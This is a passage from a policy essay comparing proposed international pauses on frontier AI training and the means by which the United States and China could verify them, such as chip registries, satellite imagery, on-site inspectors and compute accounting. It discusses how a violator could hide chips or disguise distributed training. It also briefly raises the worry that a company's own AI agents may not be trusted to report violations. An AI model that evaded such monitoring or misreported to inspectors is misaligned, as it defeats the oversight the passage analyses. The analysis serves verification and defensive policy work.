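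The hardwired pause depends especially heavily on this question. Its authors told readers of Mint that it could last a decade or more, depending partly on gains in training efficiency. It would slow some research, because scientists would have few training-capable chips for their experiments. But AI agents on inference-only chips could still read papers, write code and think up new algorithms, and people could test the ideas when the pause ended. (Whether that would make the end of a pause more dangerous is a separate question.)

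One participant suggested a variant that reverses Plan A's priorities. Governments would limit the supply of chips and let algorithmic research continue, expecting the shortage to slow it. The participant guessed that this could gain 15 to 30 years in many possible futures. The hardwired pause is similar in that it also restricts hardware more tightly than ideas.

### Who would have to join, and for how long

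MIRI argues that a pause must eventually be global. It estimates that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If only the United States and China stopped, the next competitor would reach the present frontier in perhaps a couple of years. Nobody knows how much longer these competitors would then need to build superintelligence. The draft therefore has the two countries lead a coalition, govern it through an Executive Council and press other countries to join. They would start with export controls and sanctions against countries that refused.

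The hardwired pause proposal covers only a case in which the United States and China both want to stop, provided each can verify that the other has stopped. Other countries also matter because they supply the chip industry. Only one company, ASML in the Netherlands, makes the most advanced machines for printing chips, and it depends on mirrors from a single German firm, Zeiss. If these governments cooperated, nobody could easily build new factories for chips that can train AI. Fithian told Nautilus that China can make the second-best type of printing machine but still needs foreign parts. If either superpower refused to pause, he thinks export restrictions could slow that country a lot but probably not stop it.

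Plan A also depends on an agreement between the United States and China, though Kokotajlo now thinks the United States should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to match the rules. He expects that slowing American companies would slow Chinese ones too, because Chinese companies build largely on American advances. Plan A would give China access to algorithms and time to catch up. In *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, Friedman considers these the concessions most likely to make the plan unacceptable in Washington. China might also refuse. International Business Times' *OpenAI And Anthropic Want To Slow AI* (2026) reports that Chinese researchers rejected calls for a slowdown and preferred targeted safeguards.

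The United States could begin IFP's programme alone. Many of its 23 measures are preparations, such as a budget of at least $84 million a year for CAISI, the federal centre that tests AI models, and a demonstration data centre whose activities outsiders could verify. Others would extend the American lead over China through tighter controls on chips and chipmaking equipment. IFP argues that a larger lead would give the United States more time and more influence in negotiations. Pursuing that lead could also persuade Beijing that American talk of safety was an attempt to hold China back, which would make a joint pause harder to reach.

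In *How to pace the US frontier*, the AI Futures Project proposes a more drastic step, a temporary US pause on improving frontier models, including those that companies use only internally. It sees the pause as a stopgap until better rules are ready. The government could enforce the pause by requiring companies to use all their computing power on inference for outside customers. That would stop Anthropic's thousands of research agents, but it would also stop safety experiments.

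The designs also differ in when the pause would end. Plan A aims to delay superintelligence until around 2040. The hardwired pause would last about ten years, although efficiency gains might force governments to end it sooner. MIRI would keep its halt in place until certain conditions were met. These might include an alignment field with a record of solving problems over several years, agreement among experts that the methods work on superintelligence, and a single AI project under global monitoring. A halt that required such a record would probably last several years. IFP's proposal has no set length, since companies could return to the restricted research once they had made it safer.

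How capable AI is when the pause begins matters as much as how long the pause lasts. MIRI designed its rules for a halt before AI could substantially automate AI research. If AI can already do that, MIRI accepts that governments would have to control inference as well as training, which would require more intrusive checks. Its draft would need extra rules to serve as a pause near human level. Plan A allows for human-level systems from the start. The hardwired pause would preserve whatever models regulators had approved, so if it began late, people could run human-level AI researchers on a very large number of inference-only chips.

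| | Plan A | Hardwired pause | MIRI's draft | IFP's proposal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What it would forbid | Rapid gains from automated AI R&D; for several years, any system above expert level | Making training-capable chips; training new frontier models | Training above 10^24 FLOP; more than 16 H100s outside monitored sites; research towards superintelligence | No general ban; incentives to leave research that crosses a risk threshold |
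| What would stay legal | Wide use of AI; more chips; new models up to expert level | Approved models on inference-only chips; training for research in special sites | Existing safe uses; small training runs; specialised AI | Existing models, new applications, safety research and most development |
| Who must join | United States and China, then others | United States and China, with help from chip suppliers | United States and China first, then nearly all countries | United States can start alone |
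| How long | About ten years, to 2040 | About ten years, depending on efficiency gains | Until it is safe to resume, possibly decades | No fixed length |
| What it assumes | Governments can hold back algorithms while chips multiply | Chips can be good at inference and bad at training; old chips can be found | Large training runs remain necessary; the halt starts before AI automates research | Regulators can recognise risky research in time |

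IFP's proposal is the easiest to start but would delay superintelligence the least, if at all. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues say they are not certain that the benefits of pacing outweigh its downsides. A government that wanted a five-to-ten-year delay would need one of the other designs or something equally strict, though it could use many of IFP's measures to prepare.

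### Limits on compute, a count of chips and a rule for later improvements

All of these designs depend on some control over computing power. MIRI would limit each training run, the hardwired pause would limit the supply of suitable chips, Plan A would regulate what large data centres may do, and IFP would move chips away from risky work. Computing power can be counted, and the United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) notes that a small number of companies hold most of it.

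A limit on computing would be hard to enforce unless governments knew where the chips were. According to *The Closing Window* (2026), new chips are much easier to track than those already sold, because only a few factories make the best ones. Chips already in China, for example, would be hard to count. The Hindustan Times' *America's new chip controls will hit China's AI industry hard* reports an IFP estimate that China's AI developers get nearly a quarter of their computing power by remote access and a further fifth from smuggled chips. If the remote chips are all abroad, smuggled chips make up about a quarter of the computing power inside the country, and a count based on legal sales would miss them.

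Plan A would need a far more complete count because it would allow more chips. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* says that the United States could be confident that at least 98.5% of China's chips were in sites it could audit, and that China would have the same assurance about American chips. Suppose a country had a million chips as powerful as an H100 and hid 1.5% of them. Those 15,000 chips could do about 1.9 × 10^26 FLOP in a year, which is 190 times MIRI's limit but only about a seventh of the estimate for Astra. If the country's stock grew a hundredfold, as the world's does by 2033 in Plan A, the same 1.5% could do the work of about 14 Astra runs in a year.

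Governments would also need a rule for improvements that don't require a large new training run. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) says they may have to restrict inference to prevent uncontrolled automated AI R&D, and perhaps restrict algorithmic progress too. IFP's thresholds would cover automated research directly. MIRI would ban some research, and Plan A would slow and publish it. The hardwired pause would limit experiments by making suitable chips scarce, but the proposal's caveat about efficiency suggests it would eventually need a rule on research too.

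The rules for training after the main run need particular care. Training a trillion-parameter model on another billion tokens takes about 6 × 10^21 FLOP, which is below even MIRI's threshold for monitoring. If a rule counted that training separately, a company could keep improving a frontier model in small steps without starting a large run. If the rule added it to the original total, any further training of a model like Astra would break the 10^24 limit, even if it made the model safer. Governments could instead allow only approved changes, and AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* suggests that foreign inspectors inside the companies could check such limits. The inspectors would have to distinguish safety repairs from capability gains, though some changes would be both.

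## How could rival states check that training has stopped?

Neither the United States nor China would keep to a limit on training for long if it suspected the other of breaking it. The size of frontier training runs helps inspectors. If 100,000 chips each did 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, as an Nvidia H100 typically does, they would perform about 5 × 10^26 FLOP in 150 days. That is roughly the size of the largest run for which Epoch AI had published an estimate by September 2025. A country with 1,000 such chips hidden would need about 41 years to do the same.

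Astra probably took even more, judging by Fithian's estimate of its chips and training time. He told Nautilus that cheating on this scale would be more like stealing the Louvre's entire Renaissance collection than stealing the Mona Lisa.

Inspectors need to be able to find different things depending on what the agreement forbids. The table uses the same speed per chip and leaves out every other difficulty a violator would have.

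| Hidden chips | Time to reach 10^24 FLOP (MIRI's limit) | Time to reach 5 × 10^26 FLOP | Time to reach 1.3 × 10^27 FLOP (estimate for Astra) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 months | 410 years | 1,000 years |
| 1,000 | 29 days | 41 years | 100 years |
| 10,000 | 3 days | 4 years | 10 years |
| 100,000 | 7 hours | 5 months | 1 year |

If the aim is to prevent another Astra, inspectors can afford to miss 1,000 chips. If the aim is to enforce MIRI's limit, they can't. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), who wrote MIRI's draft, also cap further training of an existing model at 10^23 FLOP, which 1,000 chips would pass in three days. Breaking a low limit is less dangerous than training a frontier model, so inspectors would have longer to respond, but they would have to look for much smaller projects. (Better training methods would shorten every time in the table.)

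Inspectors also have to find a violation while other countries can still respond. The economist Li Gan models this with illustrative figures in *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026). A country that starts six months behind a paused leader and keeps developing AI would catch up in 12 months, or in 4.4 months if it had as many chips as the leader. A rival with that many chips would therefore need much closer monitoring. For a 90% chance of detecting the violation in time, inspectors would need about a 41% chance of detection each month, compared with about 17% in the slower case.

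### Finding the chips

AI chips are expensive, so buying them leaves financial records. Fithian points out that an American business that buys $10 million of computers will report the purchase to the tax authorities to avoid losing a large tax saving. A government could go further and hold a chip census, in which every owner registers its chips and reports each sale. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) thought such a registry could be running within a year. In *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025) would add identity checks on buyers and a chain of custody, which is a record of everyone who handles a chip between the factory and the data centre.

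Public records already show who owns most frontier AI chips. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reports that Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million to the companies that own them. Epoch AI attributed another 1.1 million to China, and the rest belong to smaller companies or unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that investigators could trace many of these too, leaving around a million untraced. If one state held a million H100s and could use them together, it could finish the run in the first example in 15 days. That is very unlikely, but the possibility makes public records alone far from sufficient.

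Governments could do better, since they can demand to see a company's books. But official records are least reliable for smuggled chips, which Chinese developers use for some of their computing. Knowing who owns chips also doesn't establish where they are. Epoch AI had located only 15% of the chips, although it was looking just for large sites.

Satellites can find some data centres, because a data centre turns almost all its electricity into heat and the equipment that removes the heat is visible from above. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that satellites reliably find sites that use more than 10 megawatts, enough for about 10,000 H100s. Such a site needs only about 2,000 square metres of floor but has a large array of cooling towers, which few buildings of that size have. In one test, a program that searched satellite images found every data centre above 10 megawatts and missed all four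 below it. Four is a small sample, but smaller sites do look much more like ordinary commercial buildings.

Electricity records also become less useful for data centres below about the same size. A 2023 estimate counted between 335 and 1,325 data centres above 10 megawatts worldwide, few enough for inspectors to check each one. It counted 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 megawatts, and millions of other businesses use as much power as the smallest of these. Inspectors would also need the cooperation of the electricity companies, whereas a country can use its own satellites without asking anyone.

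These limits apply to sites that nobody is trying to hide. Koopmanschap and Barten do not rule out that a determined state could hide 10,000 or even 100,000 chips, though they think hiding 100,000 would be difficult. According to the table above, 100,000 chips could finish a frontier run in five months, so satellites alone can't provide enough assurance. These figures come from public research, and intelligence agencies may be able to detect more.

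Scher and Thiergart would therefore focus on tracking chips instead of searching for buildings. Fewer than 20 factories make the most advanced chips, and only three companies make the fast memory those chips need. Inspectors could check what each factory produces and follow the chips to registered data centres. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* rates shipment tracking as ready to use, but expects factory inspections to take significant effort to set up. A factory shutdown would be easier to check, because it would show in satellite images and electricity use.

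If every new chip goes to a monitored site, a violator's hidden stock cannot grow, so governments have to search for hidden chips only once, when the agreement begins. The main weakness is the chips made before then, and a long pause needs a very complete count of them. For a training run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP to take a violator at least ten years, the count can miss no more than about 4,100 H100s, or 0.4% of the total in a country with a million. Plan A's count might miss 15,000, enough to finish the run in under three years.

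### Watching the chips that inspectors know about

Inspectors can start by checking that the chips declared at a registered data centre are there. Each chip has a unique identifier, so inspectors can check a random sample instead of every chip. If an owner has declared 100,000 chips and 1% are missing, inspectors who look for 300 randomly chosen chips have a 95% chance of finding at least one missing. If only 0.1% are missing, they must look for 3,000 to have the same chance.

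Cameras and guarded gates can then show that no chips leave between visits. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to similar gate monitoring in the START nuclear weapons treaty. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) classes physical inspection as possible today, but labour-intensive and not continuous. Remote inspection could reduce the labour. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) describes video inspection of data centres as relatively established, and suggests that governments could practise these methods on export controls before needing them for a treaty.

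Counting a country's chips doesn't show what they are being used for. The simplest way for the country to prove that they are not training a model is to turn them off and let the rival's inspectors confirm that they are off. *The Closing Window* treats this as a last resort, because the country would lose all the economic benefit of running AI. The other checks are meant to let inference continue.

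One option is to slow the links between groups of chips. Scher and Thiergart suggest groups of about 128. Inspectors could confirm the limit by looking at the network equipment, without seeing any code. The limit might be too strict for inference that involves images or video.

This check works much better against large runs than small ones. A group of 128 H100s would need about 320 years to perform 5 × 10^26 FLOP, but would pass MIRI's limit of 10^24 in seven and a half months. Under MIRI's rules, inspectors would therefore need to know what each group was doing.

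To find out, they could require operators to log all the work that their chips do, and then test whether the log is true. Scher and Thiergart describe two ways to test it:

- Inspectors could rerun randomly chosen parts of the logged work and see whether they get the same results. They would have to do this in a data centre that both countries trusted to leak nothing.
- Inspectors could watch approved work once, with access to the code, and record how much power the chips draw. Later they would look only at the power, and return if the pattern changed.

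Inspectors would also need evidence that nobody had rewritten the log. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes fingerprinting everything that enters and leaves a group of chips, so that inspectors have raw evidence to check the log against. The method doesn't require a processor that both sides trust, but it applies only to chips that a country has declared.

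The inspectors then add up the work they have confirmed and see how much chip time is left. A million H100s can perform about 1.3 × 10^28 FLOP in a year, and the run in the first example is 4% of that. Inspectors would have to account for 96% of the year's chip time to rule out such a run, and more than 99.99% to rule out a run of 10^24 FLOP. Even honest accounts may not be that exact. Scher and Thiergart point out that chips often repeat calculations during training to save memory, so a run logged as 10^25 FLOP might have used 1.5 × 10^25.

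Some training also resembles inference. When a model attempts tasks during reinforcement learning, the chips work in the same way as when the model answers customers, and only the use of the output differs. Measurements of a chip's power or network traffic may not reveal that training is happening, so inspectors would need to see the code, track where the output goes or verify that the model's parameters stay the same.

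Devices built into chips could eventually help check that training has stopped. Several servers could work out roughly where a chip is by timing its replies to their signals. A signal travels about 200 kilometres through optical fibre in a millisecond, so if the round trip takes 5 milliseconds, the chip is at most about 500 kilometres away. The chip signs its reply with a secret key, so the check is reliable only if that key is well protected. Scher and Thiergart suspect that existing chips are not secure enough against the most capable states.

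A more ambitious design puts a small secure processor next to each AI chip, inside a case that destroys the chip if anyone tampers with it. The processor could limit which other chips the AI chip exchanges data with, or compare the contents of the AI chip's memory with the log. Engineers could fit it to existing AI chips. Inference-only chips would make most of these checks unnecessary. But each country would have to be sure that the other had not built a secret weakness into the devices.

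### What people could reveal

Secret projects need staff, who could reveal them. Scher and Thiergart estimate that only hundreds to thousands of experts can contribute to frontier AI development or advanced chipmaking. Governments could ask where these people work, interview them and notice if many of them disappeared from public life. According to the United Nations, legal protection would let employees confirm or contradict their employers' claims. Intelligence agencies would also keep looking for hidden projects, as they do for nuclear ones.

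To illustrate with invented numbers, if each person on a secret project has a 1% chance of reporting it in a given year, a project of 200 people has an 87% chance of being reported that year, and a project of 20 people has an 18% chance. These figures assume that people decide independently, which they probably wouldn't in a country that punished leaks severely. Like satellites, whistleblowers are most useful against large projects, but they can also reveal things that no measurement of a chip would show, such as what a project is for.

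### What exists today

Scher and Thiergart rated how feasible each mechanism was and estimated how long it would take to design and put into use. "High" means they knew of no major technical obstacle. "Medium" means some invention was necessary, but fewer than 200 experts could probably manage it in a year. Their time estimates assume a political effort comparable to the American response to the attacks of 11 September 2001. The 2025 ratings use a different scale and come from *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, which Scher co-wrote.

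| Mechanism | 2024 rating and time needed | 2025 rating |
|---|---|---|
| Register of chips, owners and locations | High, under 1 year | High (for tracking shipments) |
| Satellite images | High, under 1 year | Not rated for data centres |
| Counting chips in data centres | High, under 1 year | High |
| Limits on links between chips | High, under 1 year | High |
| Keeping track of key experts | High, under 1 year | High |
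| Comparing power use with approved work | High, under 2 years | High |
| Rerunning declared work | Medium, 1 to 5 years | Not rated separately |
| Inference-only chips | Medium, 1 to 4 years | Medium |
| Chips that prove their location | High, 2 to 4 years | Low |
| Secure processors that monitor chips | Medium, 2 to 5 years | Low |

The two ratings for chips that prove their location can both be right, although they look contradictory. On the 2025 scale, "low" means that no working prototype exists yet or that important details are unsettled, and engineers may know how to build something that does not yet exist. Whistleblower programmes and espionage rate "high" on the same scale.

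All of these figures are the judgements of a few researchers at MIRI, which favours a halt. The 2024 times assume an effort that no government has made, so the time since then can't be subtracted from them. Fithian told Nautilus in the autumn of 2026 that the tools were still in development and would probably take some time to become solid. By the table's estimates, the checks that depend on people, paperwork and cameras could start soon, while those that would protect a country's secrets mostly need years of work.

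Using deliberately pessimistic assumptions, the Oxford Martin School's *Verification for International AI Governance* similarly found that countries could probably verify rules on AI in data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort. It also found that they could verify some agreements with existing hardware.

### Inspectors inside the companies

Felix Choussat and Adam Khoja of the Center for AI Safety think governments could start checking now. In August 2026 they proposed "whole-lab inspection" in AI Frontiers, under which the United States and China would place inspectors inside each other's leading AI companies. The inspectors could enter offices and data centres and question staff. They could read, but not change, the company's messages, code, work logs and records of computer use.

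Companies already collect most of this information. According to Choussat and Khoja, most AI companies record their employees' screens and keystrokes to produce training data, and they save logs of the jobs that run on their chips. Inspectors could start with the jobs that use the most computing power and ask what they are for. They could also check how long AI agents work without supervision, how much computing power goes to the company's own agents, and whether any agent can start a training run. If the agreement limited training after the main run, inspectors could check which abilities the training data was meant to improve.

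This would solve several problems that instruments on chips cannot. For example, an inspector who can read the code doesn't have to guess from a power meter whether a job is training or inference. The proposal is also consistent with Scher and Thiergart's view that greater access can often replace technology that doesn't exist yet.

But with tens of thousands of AI agents at work in Anthropic alone, there would be far too much for people to read. Choussat and Khoja suggest that inspectors use AI to search the records, either the company's own agents or outside ones they trust. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* gives automated auditors its lowest rating for readiness, and human auditors based inside companies a medium one. If the agreement exists because people can't yet trust advanced AI, inspectors also have reason to be wary of relying on the company's own agents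 to report violations.

Whole-lab inspection covers only the projects that inspectors can enter. To find hidden ones, Choussat and Khoja would compare chipmakers' sales records with the chips in the known projects, and use satellites and electricity data as an extra precaution. They consider this fairly straightforward because so few companies make the chips. Koopmanschap and Barten expect the search for hidden chips to be the first part of verification to fail as smaller projects become dangerous. Choussat and Khoja's confidence is reasonable for runs the size of Astra's if governments get full access to the sales records, but much less so for a limit as low as MIRI's.

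On 24 November, the Safe AI Forum published a more cautious assessment by Chinese and Western researchers, *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026). It starts from the need to turn a broad goal into a claim that someone can check. For example, "no dangerous training" is too vague for an inspector, so the claim might instead be "no run above 10^24 FLOP at this site since January". The paper distinguishes verification based on oversight, which would include whole-lab inspection, from verification based on proof and on infrastructure.

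Shih and colleagues say the mechanisms vary in maturity, and think that finding arrangements both countries would accept will take more research, more testing and talks with officials and companies. This is consistent with Choussat and Khoja, who claim only that inspection is technically possible and that the rest depends on politics. But it suggests that governments could not start inspections as soon as they decided to stop training. They would first have to agree on who would inspect, what inspectors could read and what would count as a violation.

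American and Chinese scientists could do some of that work before any agreement. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) points to the 1988 Joint Verification Experiment, in which American and Soviet scientists measured nuclear explosions at each other's test sites to try out their methods. In a modern version, both countries might try to detect a training run in a purpose-built data centre. The Institute for Progress recommends that Washington use its AI dialogue with China to prepare verification measures.

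### Secrets

Giving inspectors more access also lets them learn more of a country's secrets. Scher and Thiergart warn that by the time countries need verification, the code and parameters of their best models could be among their most sensitive secrets, comparable to the location of nuclear weapons. A country might therefore refuse inspection even if it did not intend to cheat.

Choussat and Khoja reply that the secrets are already unsafe, so inspectors would learn little that their government could not steal anyway. Employees move between companies and discuss breakthroughs on Slack, and a state can bribe staff or break into networks.

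That may be true today, but one purpose of a pause is to give companies time to protect their models. The better they do this, the more valuable an inspector's access becomes to a rival. The comparison with nuclear inspections, which Choussat and Khoja also make, is imperfect because an inspector who counts warheads learns little about how to build one, whereas an inspector who reads a laboratory's research logs may learn how to train a better model. If the agreement then collapsed, each country could resume training with the other's best methods.

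States could limit what inspections reveal to a rival. Scher and Thiergart suggest using a neutral party, or inspectors who live at the site and have limited contact with their own government. Cryptography may also help. As Lawfare explains, one country can run an agreed program on its private data and prove to another that the result is correct, without showing the data. For example, the program could read a data centre's complete logs and report only whether any run had exceeded the limit.

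Some Chinese experts are interested in this too. Dong argues in *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, on Tsinghua University's website, that modern cryptography can already prove to outsiders that something happened without revealing a model's parameters or data. The mathematics does allow this, but the proof is only as trustworthy as the machine that recorded the data, and building machines that both Washington and Beijing trust is one of the unfinished tasks in the table above.

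Governments that want to start a pause within a year would therefore have to reveal a great deal to each other. If they waited for devices and proofs that reveal less, they might spend several years preparing while AI continued to improve.

### Research that needs few chips

Checks on computing power are weakest against small experiments. A laboratory with 1,000 hidden chips would need at least a century to train a new Astra, but it could run 48,000 half-hour experiments like Claude's every day. A laboratory with only the 16 H100s that MIRI's draft would let anyone keep without monitoring could run 768 a day. Such experiments can't show how an idea performs in a frontier model, but they can help researchers choose which ideas to test at a larger scale.

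*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) explores how countries could check that research has stopped. Monitoring chips would help detect only experiments run on chips that inspectors know about, and some research consists of reading, thinking and writing code, which requires hardly any chips. Inspectors could look at what researchers and AI agents are working on in the companies they can enter. Elsewhere, they would depend mostly on interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence.

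Two governments could therefore be fairly confident that neither was training a much larger model, if they found nearly all the existing chips. They would have much weaker evidence that neither was developing better methods. If a pause also had to stop such research, each government would have to let the other's inspectors read its researchers' messages and question its scientists. Even then, neither government could rule out research by people its inspectors didn't know about.

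## Why is a ten-year pause harder to keep than a one-year pause?

Secret research on training methods would matter little in a one-year pause but could matter more than anything else in a ten-year pause, because each time methods improve, developers can train a more capable model within the same FLOP limit.

### How quickly a fixed limit weakens

Estimates of how fast algorithmic efficiency rises differ by more than a factor of ten, partly because they measure different things. The lowest of the three main estimates comes from Ho and colleagues, who in 2024 compared 231 language models from 2012 to 2023. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) reports their finding that the computing needed to reach a fixed performance in pretraining, the main training run, halved every 8.4 months (95% interval 4.5 to 14.3 months). Efficiency therefore grew by a factor of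 about 2.7 a year, which people usually round to three.

In December 2025 Epoch AI estimated the yearly gain at about six times, with a range from 1 (no improvement) to 50. In the same month a MIRI researcher estimated that the computing needed to catch up with an existing capability falls by a factor of 16 to 60 each year. Catching up is probably easier because latecomers can copy methods that work and train on the answers of better models. A violator trying to match Astra could do this, but one trying to surpass every existing model would have no better model to copy.

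In the earlier example, 1,000 hidden chips needed 41 years for a frontier training run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP. The table shows how long they would need to train an equally capable model after methods had improved at a constant rate. In the last column, the violator waits for better methods and starts at the best moment. These illustrative figures ignore every other difficulty a violator would have.

| Yearly gain in efficiency | Training time after 1 year of pause | Training time after 5 years | Earliest finish, from the start of the pause |
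|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 times | 32 years | 11 years | 13 years |
| 3 times | 14 years | 2 months | 4.4 years |
| 6 times | 7 years | 2 days | 3 years |
| 16 times | 2.6 years | 21 minutes | 2.1 years |
| 60 times | 8 months | 2 seconds | 1.5 years |

The highest rates in the table can't last for five years, because they imply training a frontier model in two seconds. They might last for one year, but even then the violator would not finish within the year. A five-year pause is less secure, because at three times a year or faster the violator would finish before the pause ended. After ten years, training would take 3 years at the lowest rate in the table and about six hours at three times a year.

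The 1,000 chips would need more than five years in all only if the gain stayed below about 2.5 times a year, and more than ten only if it stayed below about 1.45 times. Finding all but 100 of the hidden chips would raise the ten-year limit only to about 1.9 times a year, which is still below Ho and colleagues' estimate.

According to *The Closing Window*, better training methods weaken a limit in two ways. Companies could train more dangerous models in monitored data centres without exceeding the limit, though governments could prevent this by lowering it. People with small unmonitored clusters could also train better models, and a lower limit would not stop them because inspectors can't see their clusters.

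Lowering the limit on training compute also becomes impractical after a while. MIRI's draft, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, sets the limit at 10^24 FLOP. If training efficiency tripled every year, governments would have to cut the limit to about 4 × 10^21 after five years and 1.7 × 10^19 after ten to keep the permitted capability the same. A single H100 could perform 1.7 × 10^19 FLOP in half a day. If efficiency instead grew by a factor of 1.3 a year, the limit would still be about 7 × 10^22 after ten years, which inspectors could enforce much more easily.

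The draft would also need a stricter version of its rule that anyone may keep 16 H100s without monitoring. Those chips now take about five years to reach 10^24 FLOP, but after five years of threefold yearly gains they could match such a run in a week. Several owners could also split one run between their distant groups of chips, which is called distributed training. Sixty-three groups of 16 have about as many chips as the hidden stock in the example. Governments could limit the memory of unmonitored clusters or ask internet providers to look for traffic between them, but *The Closing Window* warns that a competent violator might disguise that traffic.

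Smaller projects are easier to supply as well as to house. The website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* estimates that diesel generators powering 200,000 chips inside a mountain would burn about 20 tanker truckloads of fuel a day. At the same rate, 1,000 chips would need about one truckload every ten days.

Governments that want a ten-year pause therefore have to slow research on methods or keep lowering the limit, and probably both. If they only lowered the limit, they might eventually have to inspect ordinary computers. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* gives monitoring of consumer computers its lowest readiness rating.

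### How much research would slow

Research might slow considerably even without a ban, because companies would have less reason to keep expanding it. Each improvement tends to take more work than the last, so efficiency has kept rising quickly partly because the number of researchers has grown. Tadepalli estimates that staff at leading laboratories grows by a factor of about 2.4 a year, and that AI becomes about 2.1 times as efficient each time the total amount of research done doubles.

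If research effort stayed constant from the start of the pause, these estimates imply that efficiency would rise about 6-fold in five years and 11-fold in ten, instead of 100-fold and 10,000-fold, ignoring duplicated work. Efficiency would grow by an average of about 1.3 times a year over the decade. The 1,000 hidden chips would then need about 12 years in all, so a ten-year pause could narrowly hold.

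This estimate is rough. Half the weight in Tadepalli's figure for efficiency comes from the falling cost of running models, which may not match the trend in training costs. The 95% interval for the return on research is also so wide that its ends would give five-year gains of about 2-fold and 67-fold. But the calculation suggests that governments could gain a lot just by keeping research from growing.

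A shortage of training-capable chips could slow research further if researchers need large experiments to find better methods. Gundlach and colleagues studied past gains by retraining old model designs with and without particular innovations. By Tadepalli's account, they explained a 6,930-fold gain between 2012 and 2023. Changes whose benefit depends on the scale of training contributed a factor of 2,700, and everything else contributed a factor of 2.6, or about 9% a year. Counted in doublings, about 90% of the gain depended on scale, which is also the share claimed without support in the AI Futures Project discussion.

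That result describes how much the innovations save in runs of different sizes, not how large an experiment researchers needed to discover them. It still helps enforcement, because a violator limited to small runs would probably gain less from new methods than a company with a frontier data centre. The table above may therefore overstate how fast the danger from small clusters grows.

Whitfill and Wu asked more directly whether extra researchers can make up for missing computing power, using a measure called the elasticity of substitution. At zero, the two are useful only in fixed proportions, like lorries and drivers, while well above 1, more of one can largely replace the other. Tadepalli reports that they found an elasticity of 2.58 when they counted all computing used for research, but about zero when they counted only experiments at frontier scale.

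Suppose a pause cut research computing to a tenth while AI multiplied research labour by ten, and both mattered equally to begin with. Research would slow to a tenth of its former pace if the elasticity of substitution between them were zero, but would run about 3.5 times as fast if it were 2.58. Existing data don't show which outcome is more likely. Governments could learn more during the first year or two of a pause by watching how quickly permitted research improved small models.

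A legal ban would slow research under either assumption. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* suggests banning some experiments and publications and requiring an export licence to share sensitive work. Most scientists don't want to break the law, and those who broke it would have to work without most of their colleagues. Governments could also pay researchers to work on something else, as the United States paid former Soviet weapons scientists in the 1990s.

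The same page cites as a precedent the 1975 Asilomar conference, which led to a voluntary ban on certain genetic experiments. But the biologists who agreed to that ban thought the experiments posed undue risks, while many AI researchers admire the work they would have to give up. A similar ban in AI would probably fail unless it were backed by law.

Even with a legal ban, a government could run a secret programme, but the ban would slow it because its staff could no longer read everyone else's latest results. *The Closing Window* concludes that governments would need some restrictions on research for a pause to last more than a few months. That may be too strict for a limit meant only to prevent another Astra, since in the example such a limit could still work after a year of unrestricted research. The conclusion is more convincing for limits as low as MIRI's.

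### AI researchers and models that already exist

Restrictions aimed at people become much less effective once AI can do research. *AI breakout time* points out that each new frontier model speeds up work on its successor. A pause near human level would begin with models that are already good at this work.

Tadepalli's model gives a way to estimate how much AI could help with research. Research consists of many tasks, and those that only people can do eventually limit a team's output, however many copies of an AI are running. If AI can do a share *a* of the tasks, it can multiply the team's output by at most (1 − *a*)^(−1/(1 − *s*)). The exponent depends on *s*, the elasticity of substitution between tasks, which measures how easily more work on one task can make up for less on another.

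With Tadepalli's baseline of 0.61 for s, the maximum is about 6 when AI can do half the tasks and about 370 when it can do 90% of them. At those maximums, a secret team of 20 people, which is less likely to be betrayed than a large one, might do the work of 120 people with half the tasks automated and more than 7,000 with 90% automated. If one task can't make up for another at all, s is zero and the maximums are 2 and 10. Real teams would fall short of these maximums because they would have limited chips. The model also leaves out the computing that experiments need.

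A ban on training better models should hold the share of tasks that AI can do roughly constant. This prevents self-sustaining acceleration in Tadepalli's model, where acceleration sustains itself only if that share keeps rising and efficiency improves. But the capability permitted on the first day then determines how much AI can help a violator for the next ten years. If AI made the research effort in the earlier calculation ten times as productive from the start, the run on 1,000 hidden chips could finish in just under 4 years instead of 12.

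Governments have several ways to limit this help. Inspectors inside AI companies could enforce a ban on autonomous AI research, as AI Frontiers proposes. Developers could also train models to refuse such research, and *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* rates writing this rule into a model's instructions as ready to use. But a model trained this way might also refuse to help with alignment research, and anyone who had the weights could try to train the refusal away. The same paper gives its lowest rating to models that resist such retraining.

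No one can recall methods and weights once they are public. *The Closing Window* describes both continued algorithmic progress and the release of a catastrophically dangerous model as almost impossible to reverse. The weights of the largest open models take up about one terabyte, so a copy fits on a single hard drive. A frontier model may need 10,000 to 100,000 chips to train, but only a few to run.

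Deleting a private model would not fully solve the problem either. Training puts copies of the model on many chips and saves many earlier versions. Even an honest government cannot prove to a rival that it has destroyed every copy. If human-level models exist when the pause begins, inspectors will have to spend the whole pause looking for clusters large enough to run them.

### Old chips and new factories

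A longer pause gives people more time to install chips, as well as to learn to do more with each one. In Gan's model, installed computing power keeps doubling every six months during a pause. The country that could catch up with the leader in 12 months at the start of the pause would need only 5.7 months two years later, even with the same gap in capability, because it would have many more chips.

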